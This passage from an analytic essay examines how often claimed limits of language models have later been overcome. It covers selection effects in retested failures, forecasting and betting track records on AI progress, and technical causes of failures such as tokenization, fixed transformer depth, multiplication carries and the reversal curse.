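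Scores have continued to rise steeply since these older benchmarks and models. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Some of this apparent progress would have appeared even if the models had not improved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question on a long list correctly. A critic asks each question once and publishes the ones the model gets wrong. If someone later asks the same model the published questions, it will get about half of them right, and so will seem to have overcome about half of its reported limits.

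The size of the effect depends on how the model's success rate varies across questions. If the model always passes some questions and always fails the others, there is no effect, because it would fail again on every question in the published failures. If its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will pass a third of the questions it has failed once when it tries them again. After *k* failures in a row on each question, the share is 1/(*k* + 2), which is a quarter after two failures and a twelfth after ten.

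The GPT-3 tests of 2020 show how large the effect can be, because most prompts were run twice. The first 67 pairs of runs included 59 failures, and in 20 of these (34%) the same model succeeded on the same prompt at the other setting. Most of these successes came at temperature zero, so the better setting explains many of them and luck only some, but the cause makes no difference to a reader of the published failures. Two of Alexander's four clear successes with the GPT-3 prompts (the table and the cigarette) were on prompts that the old GPT-3 had already passed once. If the new version had been no better than the old one, with a 34% chance of passing each of the six prompts, it would still have passed four or more about one time in nine.

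A stricter test uses only the prompts that GPT-3 failed at both settings. There were 17, excluding a duplicate, and the 2022 model passed 4, one of them in a reworded form. It also failed or half failed 3 of the 15 prompts that GPT-3 had passed at both settings. A pass rate of 4 in 17 is about what the formula gives for an unchanged model after two failures. The newer model was better on average at equal temperature, but it had not clearly overcome the stable failures.

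Selection cannot explain the GPT-4 result in the same way, because a model with a 50% chance of getting each of fifteen prompts right would get all of them right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Before their tests began, Marcus and Davis had tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record. They were open about this, and wrote that the totals were "essentially meaningless". One blogger agreed, and added that there could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. That figure is rhetorical, but without a record nobody can give a better one, so the tests cannot show how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general. The blogger also argued that if the game and GPT-3 had been the same model, every test would have been a failure, but that is true only if the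 model always gives the same answer. If its answers vary, a good share of the prompts would pass the second time, as they did.

The blogger also complained about the marking. In one prompt, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink cold soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued that the diner had to ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. The blogger objected that drinking soup with eyeglasses was already unrealistic. With a premise like that, it is hard to say what the right continuation would be. Some of the marks in 2022 are just as debatable. Davis and Marcus failed an otherwise sensible story about a woman who adopts a friend's dog because it ended with the dog becoming best friends with the friend's allergic daughter. Strict marking will produce a lower overtaking rate than generous marking, and Alexander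 marked more generously than Davis and Marcus.

### Tests aimed at one model

A test built from one model's failures makes later models look better than they are, even when each question is sound. Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting such failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can score well on such a test by making fewer mistakes than the old one, or by making different mistakes that the test doesn't cover. In slides entitled *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman recommends the method for studying how a model behaves, but calls it "unfixably broken" as a way to create benchmarks.

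Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models of the BERT generation. They used each model in turn to filter four existing tests, removing the questions that were easy to answer from that model's internal representation of the text. On one test, MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. No model rose in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and all fell several places except a few of the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

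The same thing happened on Adversarial NLI, where people had written the questions in the later rounds to fool RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on these questions, while most other models scored at about chance. Some of those models were weaker than RoBERTa-Large on ordinary tests. If one of these weaker models had come out a year later, its higher score would have looked like progress. But the questions were harder for all the models, and the strongest ones still did best, so the scores still reflected real differences between models.

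Filtering also tends to keep bad questions. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI, and when a stronger model did the filtering, they had disagreed more about the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Later models may pass such questions by guessing the majority's opinion, or never pass them because the answer key is wrong.

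### Failures that people remember

People are also more likely to remember inability claims that later models disproved, because the old model's foolish answer makes a good story next to the new model's sensible one. They have little reason to write again about a claim that still holds. For example, the tests of GPT-3 included four questions about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse. GPT-3 failed all four at both settings in 2020, and the newer version failed all four in 2022. None of these questions was among the fifteen prompts that Alexander chose and GPT-4 later answered.

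Critics also select their examples. Davis posted further GPT-3 failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, which he describes as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He left out about ten correct answers to variations on one story about two children and a cat. His list makes GPT-3 look worse than it was, so a later model that passed the whole list would seem to have improved more than it had.

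A third effect is that developers choose which models to release. Davis and Marcus remark that developers do not release a new version that is no better on the measures they care about. Average improvement on those measures is therefore close to certain, but individual abilities can still get worse, as in the frog example.

Researchers can avoid all three problems by settling the list of tasks in advance, including some that the old model passed, and reporting every result. The 80 prompts and the eight SuperGLUE tasks come closest to this, so they deserve more weight than Alexander's better-known fifteen.

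### What rate of overtaking is reasonable?

By Alexander's marking, when a model had failed a short written question once, later models passed it about 60% to 75% of the time two to two and a half years on. Something like a third of the failures might have disappeared without any new model, through luck or better settings. A lower figure, perhaps a half, is therefore a better starting point for estimating how often the models really changed. The higher figure is suitable for predicting only whether the next model will pass the published question, because passes due to luck or better settings also count.

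The only figure for failures that recur under different settings is that later models passed 4 of 17 such prompts in just under two years. A sample this small is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 50%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the prompts are near copies of one another. The rate was much higher over a slightly longer period that included a stronger model. In 2020, GPT-3 failed three of Alexander's six prompts (the grape juice, the bathing suit and the top) at both settings, and GPT-4 passed all three 31 months later. Three prompts are too few for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that improvement comes in jumps between model generations, so the number of generations may be a better guide than the number of years.

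Within two or three years, later models could do close to 100% of what earlier models had failed at on benchmarks with many examples and training data for each task. Adversarial NLI is a partial exception among the four benchmarks, and it is also the only one whose questions the models had not been trained for.

The rates also differ by type of question. The 2022 version of GPT-3 could work out what was left on a desk after someone had put some of the things away, and Alexander found that it could match a Greek island to its language. It still failed all four eclipse questions, which require picturing where the Sun, Earth and Moon are, and all four about eating soup without a spoon, which require some idea of how unusual objects behave. These eight questions account for a quarter of its 32 failures.

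All these tasks take a person seconds or minutes and consist of reading and writing a little English. The figure drawn from them does not show how fast models overcome failures at work that takes days, or at physical tasks such as folding laundry. A forecaster needs separate evidence for those.

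## How well have people predicted which tasks would be done, and when?

Retests like those of Marcus's prompts start from failures that somebody picked out afterwards. A forecast avoids that problem if it comes with a probability, a date or a stake, so that others can tell whether it was wrong.

### The least impressive thing GPT-4 would fail at

In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4 came out, a user of the discussion site LessWrong asked others to name the least impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do. Many of the answers in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* (2022) gave a probability, and the table shows seven of those answers.

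| What GPT-4 would fail to do | Stated probability of failure | GPT-4 | Models since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a short string of text | 65% | Succeeded, and the forecaster conceded | Trivial for any model that can run a program |
| Answer "What is today's date?" | 90% | Depends on the harness: the model alone cannot know, but a chat service can tell it | The same |
| Say what a picture made of typed characters shows | About 85% | Cannot be resolved: no set of pictures and no pass mark | Depends on the same missing details |
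| Count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond nine | Over 60% | Cannot be resolved: "reliably" has no figure | Trivial with a program |
| Explain how a new rule would change chess strategy | 70% | Succeeded, judging by the forecaster's own examples | GPT-4 had already passed |
| Learn an unfamiliar board game as complex as chess from a description, and play it as well as an average beginner | About 90% | Cannot be resolved: nobody recorded a match | GPT-6 Astra can finish unfamiliar puzzle games, but these are not contests like chess |
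| Suggest improvements to itself that an AI researcher thinks might work | 95% | Cannot be resolved: no researcher judged the ten answers that the forecast required | Developers now use models for AI programming |

Both clear results went against the forecasters. After GPT-4's release, it reversed a 76-character sentence for one user without mistakes. Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that ran a version of GPT-4, made two mistakes on the same sentence for one user, but another reported that it got three out of three prompts right. The forecaster then called the prediction "a miss", which conceded more than the evidence required. Shortly before the release, the forecaster had restated the prediction as a claim about consistently reversing strings of 100 characters, and a handful of shorter examples does not refute that.

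The chess question imagined a game in which a pawn may advance up to six squares on its first move. A good answer had to make and justify a non-obvious point, for example that a pawn with a clear path could immediately reach the far end and become a queen. Bing Chat's answers included a version of this point. Even GPT-3 gave a good answer once a user had explained in the prompt what would not count, so the forecast was already doubtful when it was made.

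Two missed forecasts, made at 65% and 70%, are not strong evidence of bad judgement. If the forecasts were well calibrated, so that events happened as often as the stated probabilities implied, and the outcomes were independent, both would miss about one time in ten. The results people reported also lean towards success, because a single correct answer takes only a minute to post.

The testers made mistakes too. One user had found that GPT-4 misjudged a game with four pebbles on a two-by-two grid, in which each player removes one pebble or two neighbouring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. Somebody later wrote that GPT-4 "solves it fine now" but posted an answer that wrongly has the first player winning. The second player can always win. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, leaving two that nobody can remove together. If the first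 player takes two, the second takes the other two.

One forecaster predicted, without giving a probability, that GPT-4 would get five-digit multiplication wrong even with a chain of thought. Asked to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer. Another user then used three prompts to make it list the partial products, check them, and add them one at a time, and it reached the correct answer, 167,632,755. The forecaster had ruled out only the use of an external program, so whether the prediction was right depends on how much other help the tester may give.

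In an earlier LessWrong thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, one user tried to estimate when models would gain the same ability. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit multiplication had risen from about 10% with 13 billion parameters to 30% with 175 billion. The user assumed that each further increase in size by the same factor would triple accuracy, and that a model with 100% accuracy on two digits would score about 10% on five. Five-digit multiplication would then take three more such increases, to about 400 trillion parameters. The user offered an even $1 bet that GPT-7 could do the multiplication for a tax return with 90% accuracy.

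The forecast's arithmetic is correct, but it assumed that accuracy would improve only with larger models. Writing out the steps and laying out the training examples better both raised accuracy without a larger model. Another participant in the thread had become less sure of a similar prediction after realising how easily a developer could generate correct multiplications to train on.

One user in the same thread made a more extreme underestimate, predicting that GPT-4, after training on the text of school science books, would correctly answer at most half of the end-of-chapter questions, and only about 1% of those that required more than recall. Nobody ran this test. But GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, so it would very likely have done better on an elementary textbook than the user predicted.

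### Do people know what existing models can do?

The people in these threads were guessing about a model they had not used. Nicholas Carlini (2023) set an easier task in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. He is a computer-security researcher who suspected that most people who speak confidently about the limits of language models don't know what current ones can do. In August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release, he published a game in which players see a question and enter the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The 28 questions include the capital of France, an integral, a chess move, a Wordle puzzle and a drawing of the US flag.

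The game scores each prediction by its log loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the player gave to what happened. Smaller losses are better. A player who leaves every answer at 50% loses 0.69 per question, while one who is 99.9% sure and wrong loses 6.9.

In the results Carlini published, players' average loss was better than 0.69, the loss from leaving every forecast at the default, on only two of the 28 questions, those about the capital of France and the integral. The average loss over all 28 was 1.40, about twice the default's and the same as if someone had given the true outcome a probability of 25% every time.

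This does not mean that most players were wrong about most questions, because the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If one player in five gives 99.9% to the wrong outcome, the average loss is about 1.4 even if everyone else is perfect. Carlini also invited readers to send in questions that revealed surprising abilities or weaknesses. If he chose his own questions the same way, they were harder to predict than a random selection.

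The game is good evidence that people were overconfident about a model they could have tried themselves. The average losses don't show whether players overestimated or underestimated the model, because a player who is wrongly certain that GPT-4 can play noughts and crosses loses as much as one who is wrongly certain that it can't.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The direction of the error is much clearer when people forecast a score. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, because Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from about 7%.

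Hypermind's software may have caused part of this error. One participant recalled that it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, and that it displayed the current record, which could pull uninformed guesses down. But the forecasts were also far off on MMLU, and Steinhardt said that he and the experts he had talked to had underestimated progress too.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of AI scores on two benchmarks for the following June. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score fell at his 66th. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus made very similar predictions and did slightly better. Those on Hypermind, another platform, did worse, despite having an extra month of information. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt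 looked at it, although he calculated that combining two published methods would already have given about 74%.

He had also listed where he expected the improvement on MATH to come from. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 percentage points, and the actual gain was 18. Most of the sources he listed contributed, but he forgot that later models would train on more data. He also forgot that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects, and this one had trained on less mathematical text.

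In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked similar questions about 2024 scores to AI specialists and to superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best model would score above 55% on MATH by then. A model reached 69.6% a year early. Many of the superforecasters had apparently not heard of Minerva, which came out close to that round's deadline. The specialists had heard of it, and their forecasts were considerably higher.

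The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but probably not enough. By August 2023, the crowd on Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 score on MMLU would exceed a level that the superforecasters had given a 5% chance of being exceeded. The crowd gave a 30% chance that the score would exceed the corresponding level in the specialists' forecast. These figures compare one forecast with a later and better-informed one, so they are weaker evidence than the MATH result.

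Steinhardt had thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did. He found that experts did better when they had to write down a probability distribution and had a small amount of money at stake. That is a good reason to distrust a specialist's passing remark that models won't manage something for years, and to ask the specialist for a numerical forecast instead.

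GPT-4's score on the MATH benchmark was about 70%, 80% or 84%, depending on the resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast came true. Steinhardt had disqualified a result about ten points above the 69.6% because its developers had trained on data that the benchmark did not allow. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% using GPT-4 with the ability to run code. One participant said that the organisers had excluded calculators and programs at the beginning of 2022, because trying every possible answer by computer does not test mathematical reasoning. Another could find no such rule in the wording of the Metaculus question.

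Forecasters have continued to underestimate much stronger models. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, reported that the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, while the actual result was 33%.

These studies are the best evidence that people underestimate progress, but they are less independent than they look. Several of them use MATH and MMLU, and Minerva's jump in performance accounts for two of the largest misses. A forecaster who was just unlucky about that one model would look badly biased in both cases.

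### Bets

Betting makes people settle the criteria before the result is known, although they may still disagree afterwards. *My Bet* explains Alexander's bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that larger image models would learn to put the right things in the right places. The terms named five scenes, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model drew at least three scenes correctly in every detail, with ten attempts at each. The loser would pay $100.

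In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander announced that he had won. He had pictures from Google's Imagen, which would not draw people, so they showed robots instead. Readers objected to the robots and to some of the details, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he announced again that he had won, this time with pictures from GPT-4o. He was right that three years would be enough, but his first announcement shows how readily a person with money on the outcome can see success in a borderline case.

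In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's exams. Caplan then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. Two months after ChatGPT's D, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. One exam did not settle the bet, but Caplan said he now expected to lose.

Marcus's bets cover much broader abilities. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence would not exist by the end of 2029. To win, Musk would have needed AI that could do at least three of five things: explain a film, explain a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a formal language. Musk never accepted, so the offer shows only how confident Marcus was.

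Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks range from understanding a new film to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The deadline has not yet passed.

At the odds they agreed, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, while Marcus needs only about 9%. Marcus could therefore accept the bet even if he thought AI would probably do all these things, so we can infer much more about Brundage's credence from the bet than about Marcus's.

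### Deadlines that passed

Optimists have missed their dates since AI research began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an unsigned website, lists both predictions. It also lists one from 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. The site marks this as false, but if Good meant a probability of about 55%, his error was small. Simon's error was larger because he expressed no doubt about his date.

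Recent forecasters have also missed their deadlines. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 claims, made by 30 people, whose dates had passed by late August 2026. Nearly half of the claims are from 2016 or later. Musk made six of them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, made three. The list contains only misses, so it doesn't show what share of dated predictions failed.

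In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus recalls two of the best-known failed predictions. In 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, which did not happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said about a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus replies that the number of radiologists keeps growing. This is a strong argument against Hinton's advice, but it does not show how well programs read scans. A hospital may need more radiologists even if a program reads some images better, since radiologists do other work and someone has to be responsible for the diagnosis.

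For *futurist predictions* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and then checked what they had predicted, which is a better method than starting from known failures. He found that both their predictions and their reasoning were generally wrong. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor famous for predicting rapid technological progress, is widely credited with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. A gap that large must be partly due to differences in grading, but some of Kurzweil's predictions were clearly wrong. In 2001, for example, he predicted that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011.

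Many of these predictions were not about language models and looked decades ahead rather than to the next release. Their track record is therefore a poor guide to next year's benchmark scores, but it is a reason to be wary of any forecast that names the year when machines will be able to do everything.

### A sceptic's record

*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026) examines someone who made the opposite mistake. Zitron runs a public-relations firm and writes a popular newsletter that argues that AI is neither useful nor profitable. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, without asking specifically for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the original posts. He dropped predictions that nobody could check or that were almost certain to come true.

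Luu found that roughly all of Zitron's predictions that had come due were wrong. In a 2024 prediction about capability, Zitron argued that models would not get any better at avoiding false statements, which would hold AI at its 2024 level. Other predictions were about business. Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini model was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more from Luu's list, that the programming company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion (it sold for $60 billion) and that the AI bubble would burst by the middle of 2026.

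Luu sometimes gave Zitron the benefit of the doubt. The audit began with a hostile list on Reddit, which included a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money. It raised more money, so the prediction was right, but Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns is almost bound to do one or the other.

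The audit has weaknesses. Luu did it while short of sleep, expected it to contain errors, and corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. He also took some of Zitron's most emphatic statements to imply 99.9999% confidence, though Zitron gave no such number and professional writers of angry commentary don't mean their words as probabilities. The conclusion still holds if Zitron was only 80% sure each time, because he should then have been right about most of the list.

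Zitron's defenders often point to claims that have no date. A reader quoted by Tsai agrees with Zitron that OpenAI and Anthropic will not earn enough to meet their commitments, and expects cheaper models to take over much of the work. That may be true, but nobody can score it yet. The forum user simianwords collected older statements, including one from 2024 that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video. One person replied that "fixed" meant becoming a business that justifies the cost, in which case better videos alone could not disprove the claim.

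Zitron gave a date for the end of the bubble, then wrote that attaching dates was not very useful. Luu noticed that Zitron gave fewer dates after that. Optimists who postpone a predicted date by a few years at least give a new date that can be checked.

Neither Zitron nor Musk is typical of his side. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that the public rewards positions that leave no room for doubt. If he is right, the forecasters with the largest audiences are likely to be among the least calibrated, and averaging an extreme sceptic's forecast with an extreme optimist's does not produce a sensible estimate.

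### Scores and consequences

One tournament asked the same forecasters about benchmark scores and wider measures of progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions out of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias towards faster or slower progress. But the forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, although chance could explain that difference.

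Prieto cautioned that the questions about computing power included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Prieto also noted that most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about today's much larger AI industry.

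Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since described a similar split. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes him as saying that the company's predictions had been roughly right about the technology and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. Altman sells the technology, so his claim about the technical predictions needs independent support, and the benchmark studies provide some. Wolfe also notes that executives may have softened their warnings about jobs to avoid alarming people. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction from outside the industry and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Some of the debate is already about these effects, and deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, proposes to bet on consequences over three years rather than on what models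 can do.

There is good evidence that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores one to three years ahead, especially forecasters who do not follow the field closely. The evidence is weak for single tasks like those in the LessWrong thread, because so few of the predictions defined what would count as success. For robotaxis, jobs and general intelligence, most of the known errors overestimated progress, though nobody has counted the correct predictions as carefully. The evidence of underestimation therefore applies more to a claim that models cannot pass a certain exam, which is about benchmark scores, than to a claim that they cannot replace the people who took it, which is about jobs.

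Forecasters in both groups were overconfident. When the Metaculus crowd's median forecast was too high, the true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. Adding a few points to every forecast would not have fixed this overconfidence, and it would have increased the errors on questions where the crowd was already too optimistic.

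## Why do some limits fall quickly while others last?

Forecasters can better predict how long a limit will last if they ask what causes it. The average rate at which claims of inability become outdated combines failures with unrelated causes, such as a model miscounting letters and a robot being unable to fold laundry. Some failures come from the form in which a model receives text, some from how little computation it can do before answering, some from its training, and some from small errors that add up over a long task. These failures vary greatly in how hard they are to fix, and a few have no known fix.

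### Letters inside tokens

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. One token often covers several letters, so the model can count them only if it has learned how the token is spelled.

Models learn much of this spelling in training. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta, spelled 94% of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B, a model of similar size, spelled 59% correctly. Every model in the study got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and became less accurate further into the token.

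*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight freely downloadable models to count the characters in a word. Accuracy fell from 98% for one-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens with reasoning off, and from 100% to 75% with reasoning on. Words with more tokens are also longer, which may explain part of the fall. A comparison with random strings is better evidence of the effect of tokens, because for most tasks the strings had the same lengths as the English words. The random strings split into tokens of about 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a statistically clear difference, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of those. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, they should have done better on English.

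Models miscount letters partly because of tokenization and partly because counting itself is hard for them. *CharBench* (2025) reports that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred in a word than on how the word broke into tokens. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to 33%, the rate for random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time.

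Language models have become better at counting letters, even though most developers still use tokens, which cause the errors, rather than building models that read single characters. A model can now spell a word out so that each letter becomes its own token, or write a one-line program that counts the letters perfectly. Larger models also make fewer mistakes. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on word length rose from 70% with 2 billion parameters to 96% with 27 billion.

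Open models still usually fail at a harder version of the task in 2026. Larni and colleagues gave eight of them passages averaging more than 2,000 characters and asked for the text between two numbered positions. The best model was right 6.75% of the time. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial models, and a model with a programming tool would do the task easily.

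### Computation before the answer

Some of the few real impossibility theorems in the debate are based on a transformer's fixed number of layers, but people often apply these theorems to the wrong tasks.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. A single pass through a transformer can compute no more than a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer, but their depth, the longest path of gates from input to output, stays the same. They can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

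Some problems appear to need more sequential steps as they get longer. For example, the obvious way to find where five cups end up after a long list of rearrangements is to follow the list one step at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) studies a problem of this kind, using the 60 rearrangements that form the group A₅. When the list is long enough, a transformer that answers immediately can do no better than a 1 in 60 guess. This result assumes that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input, which most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved.

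A chain of thought escapes the theorem because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input and so adds another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this helps for an input of length *n*:

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to *n* | Follow any fixed set of rules for updating a finite state, as in the cups problem |
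| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

A tool escapes the theorem more simply, because the calculation takes place outside the transformer.

The theorem also concerns a single model given ever longer inputs, so it does not imply failure at any particular length, and a later model with more layers may handle longer inputs. He and colleagues saw this when they trained small transformers on the rearrangement problem. Models trained without a chain could handle only short lists, but extra layers let them handle longer ones. Models with a chain solved every length up to 128 rearrangements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain before the answer.

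When the same team erased the chains of thought that open reasoning models wrote while solving competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in the chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These models depend on what they write. But nobody knows how well a model could do on such problems in a single pass, so the drop is not evidence that the problems are impossible without a chain.

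Fixed depth doesn't explain why models fail at long multiplication or at parity (whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones), though critics often say it explains these failures too. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that one layer is too few for parity, but construct a four-layer transformer that computes it for strings of any length. Dziri and colleagues granted that a transformer could in principle do their multiplication problems as well.

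The difficulty is in finding the right parameters by training. Changing any single digit of a string changes its parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that when a transformer computes a function this sensitive to its input, small changes to its parameters ruin the result, which makes the solution hard to find. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the suitable parameters occupy such a tiny region that training's random starting point will almost certainly miss it.

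Multiplication shows the difference between what a model can represent and what it learns. GPT-3 still failed on problems larger than those it had trained on after Dziri and colleagues added written working to its training examples. Longer training on questions and answers, for 420,000 steps at a cost of $50,000, did not help either. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspected that it had memorised questions and answers instead of learning the method. That was a reasonable explanation for GPT-3's failures, but it does not apply to every transformer.

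In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication in two ways. Trained on only questions and answers, it got less than 1% right. When the examples first showed all the intermediate steps and each round of training removed a few more, the model reached 100% accuracy without writing out any steps. A 12-layer model trained on only questions and answers also stayed below 1%, so the failure was not due to a lack of layers.

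The carries explain why. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ. The model has to find the total

*t*ₖ = (the sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + (the carry from position *k* − 1).

The last digit of the running total *t*ₖ is digit *k* of the product, and the remaining digits are the next carry. A digit in the middle of the product therefore depends on many pairs of digits. The ordinary model learned the three lowest digits and the highest, but never the four in between. When Bai and colleagues also trained the model to predict *t*ₖ, it learned the whole task.

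This partly explains why Shen and colleagues had such success when they made their model write products backwards. With the units first, the model works out each carry before it writes the digit that needs it. Reversing the digits is not enough on its own, since the model that failed in Bai and colleagues' study also wrote its answers backwards.

Recent models are still limited when they must answer immediately, but they can overcome this by reasoning in writing first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 98% of its multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14% with minimal reasoning. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, January 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when told to give only the answer, said that 11000 contains an odd number of ones and that 127 × 82 is 10,314 (it is 10,414). According to Redwood Research's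 *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a single pass. Someone who said in 2023 that language models could not do long multiplication without writing out the steps would still have been mostly right three years later, but the claim would have been a poor basis for predicting what people could use the models to do.

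### What training leaves out

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described a failure that comes from the training objective. A model trained on "A is B" does not learn that B is A. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained models on sentences that gave the name before the description. When they then gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random word, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

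The result seems strange because a person who learns one statement usually knows the other. But a model of this kind learns only to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a sentence that begins with Barrington's name trains it to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film.

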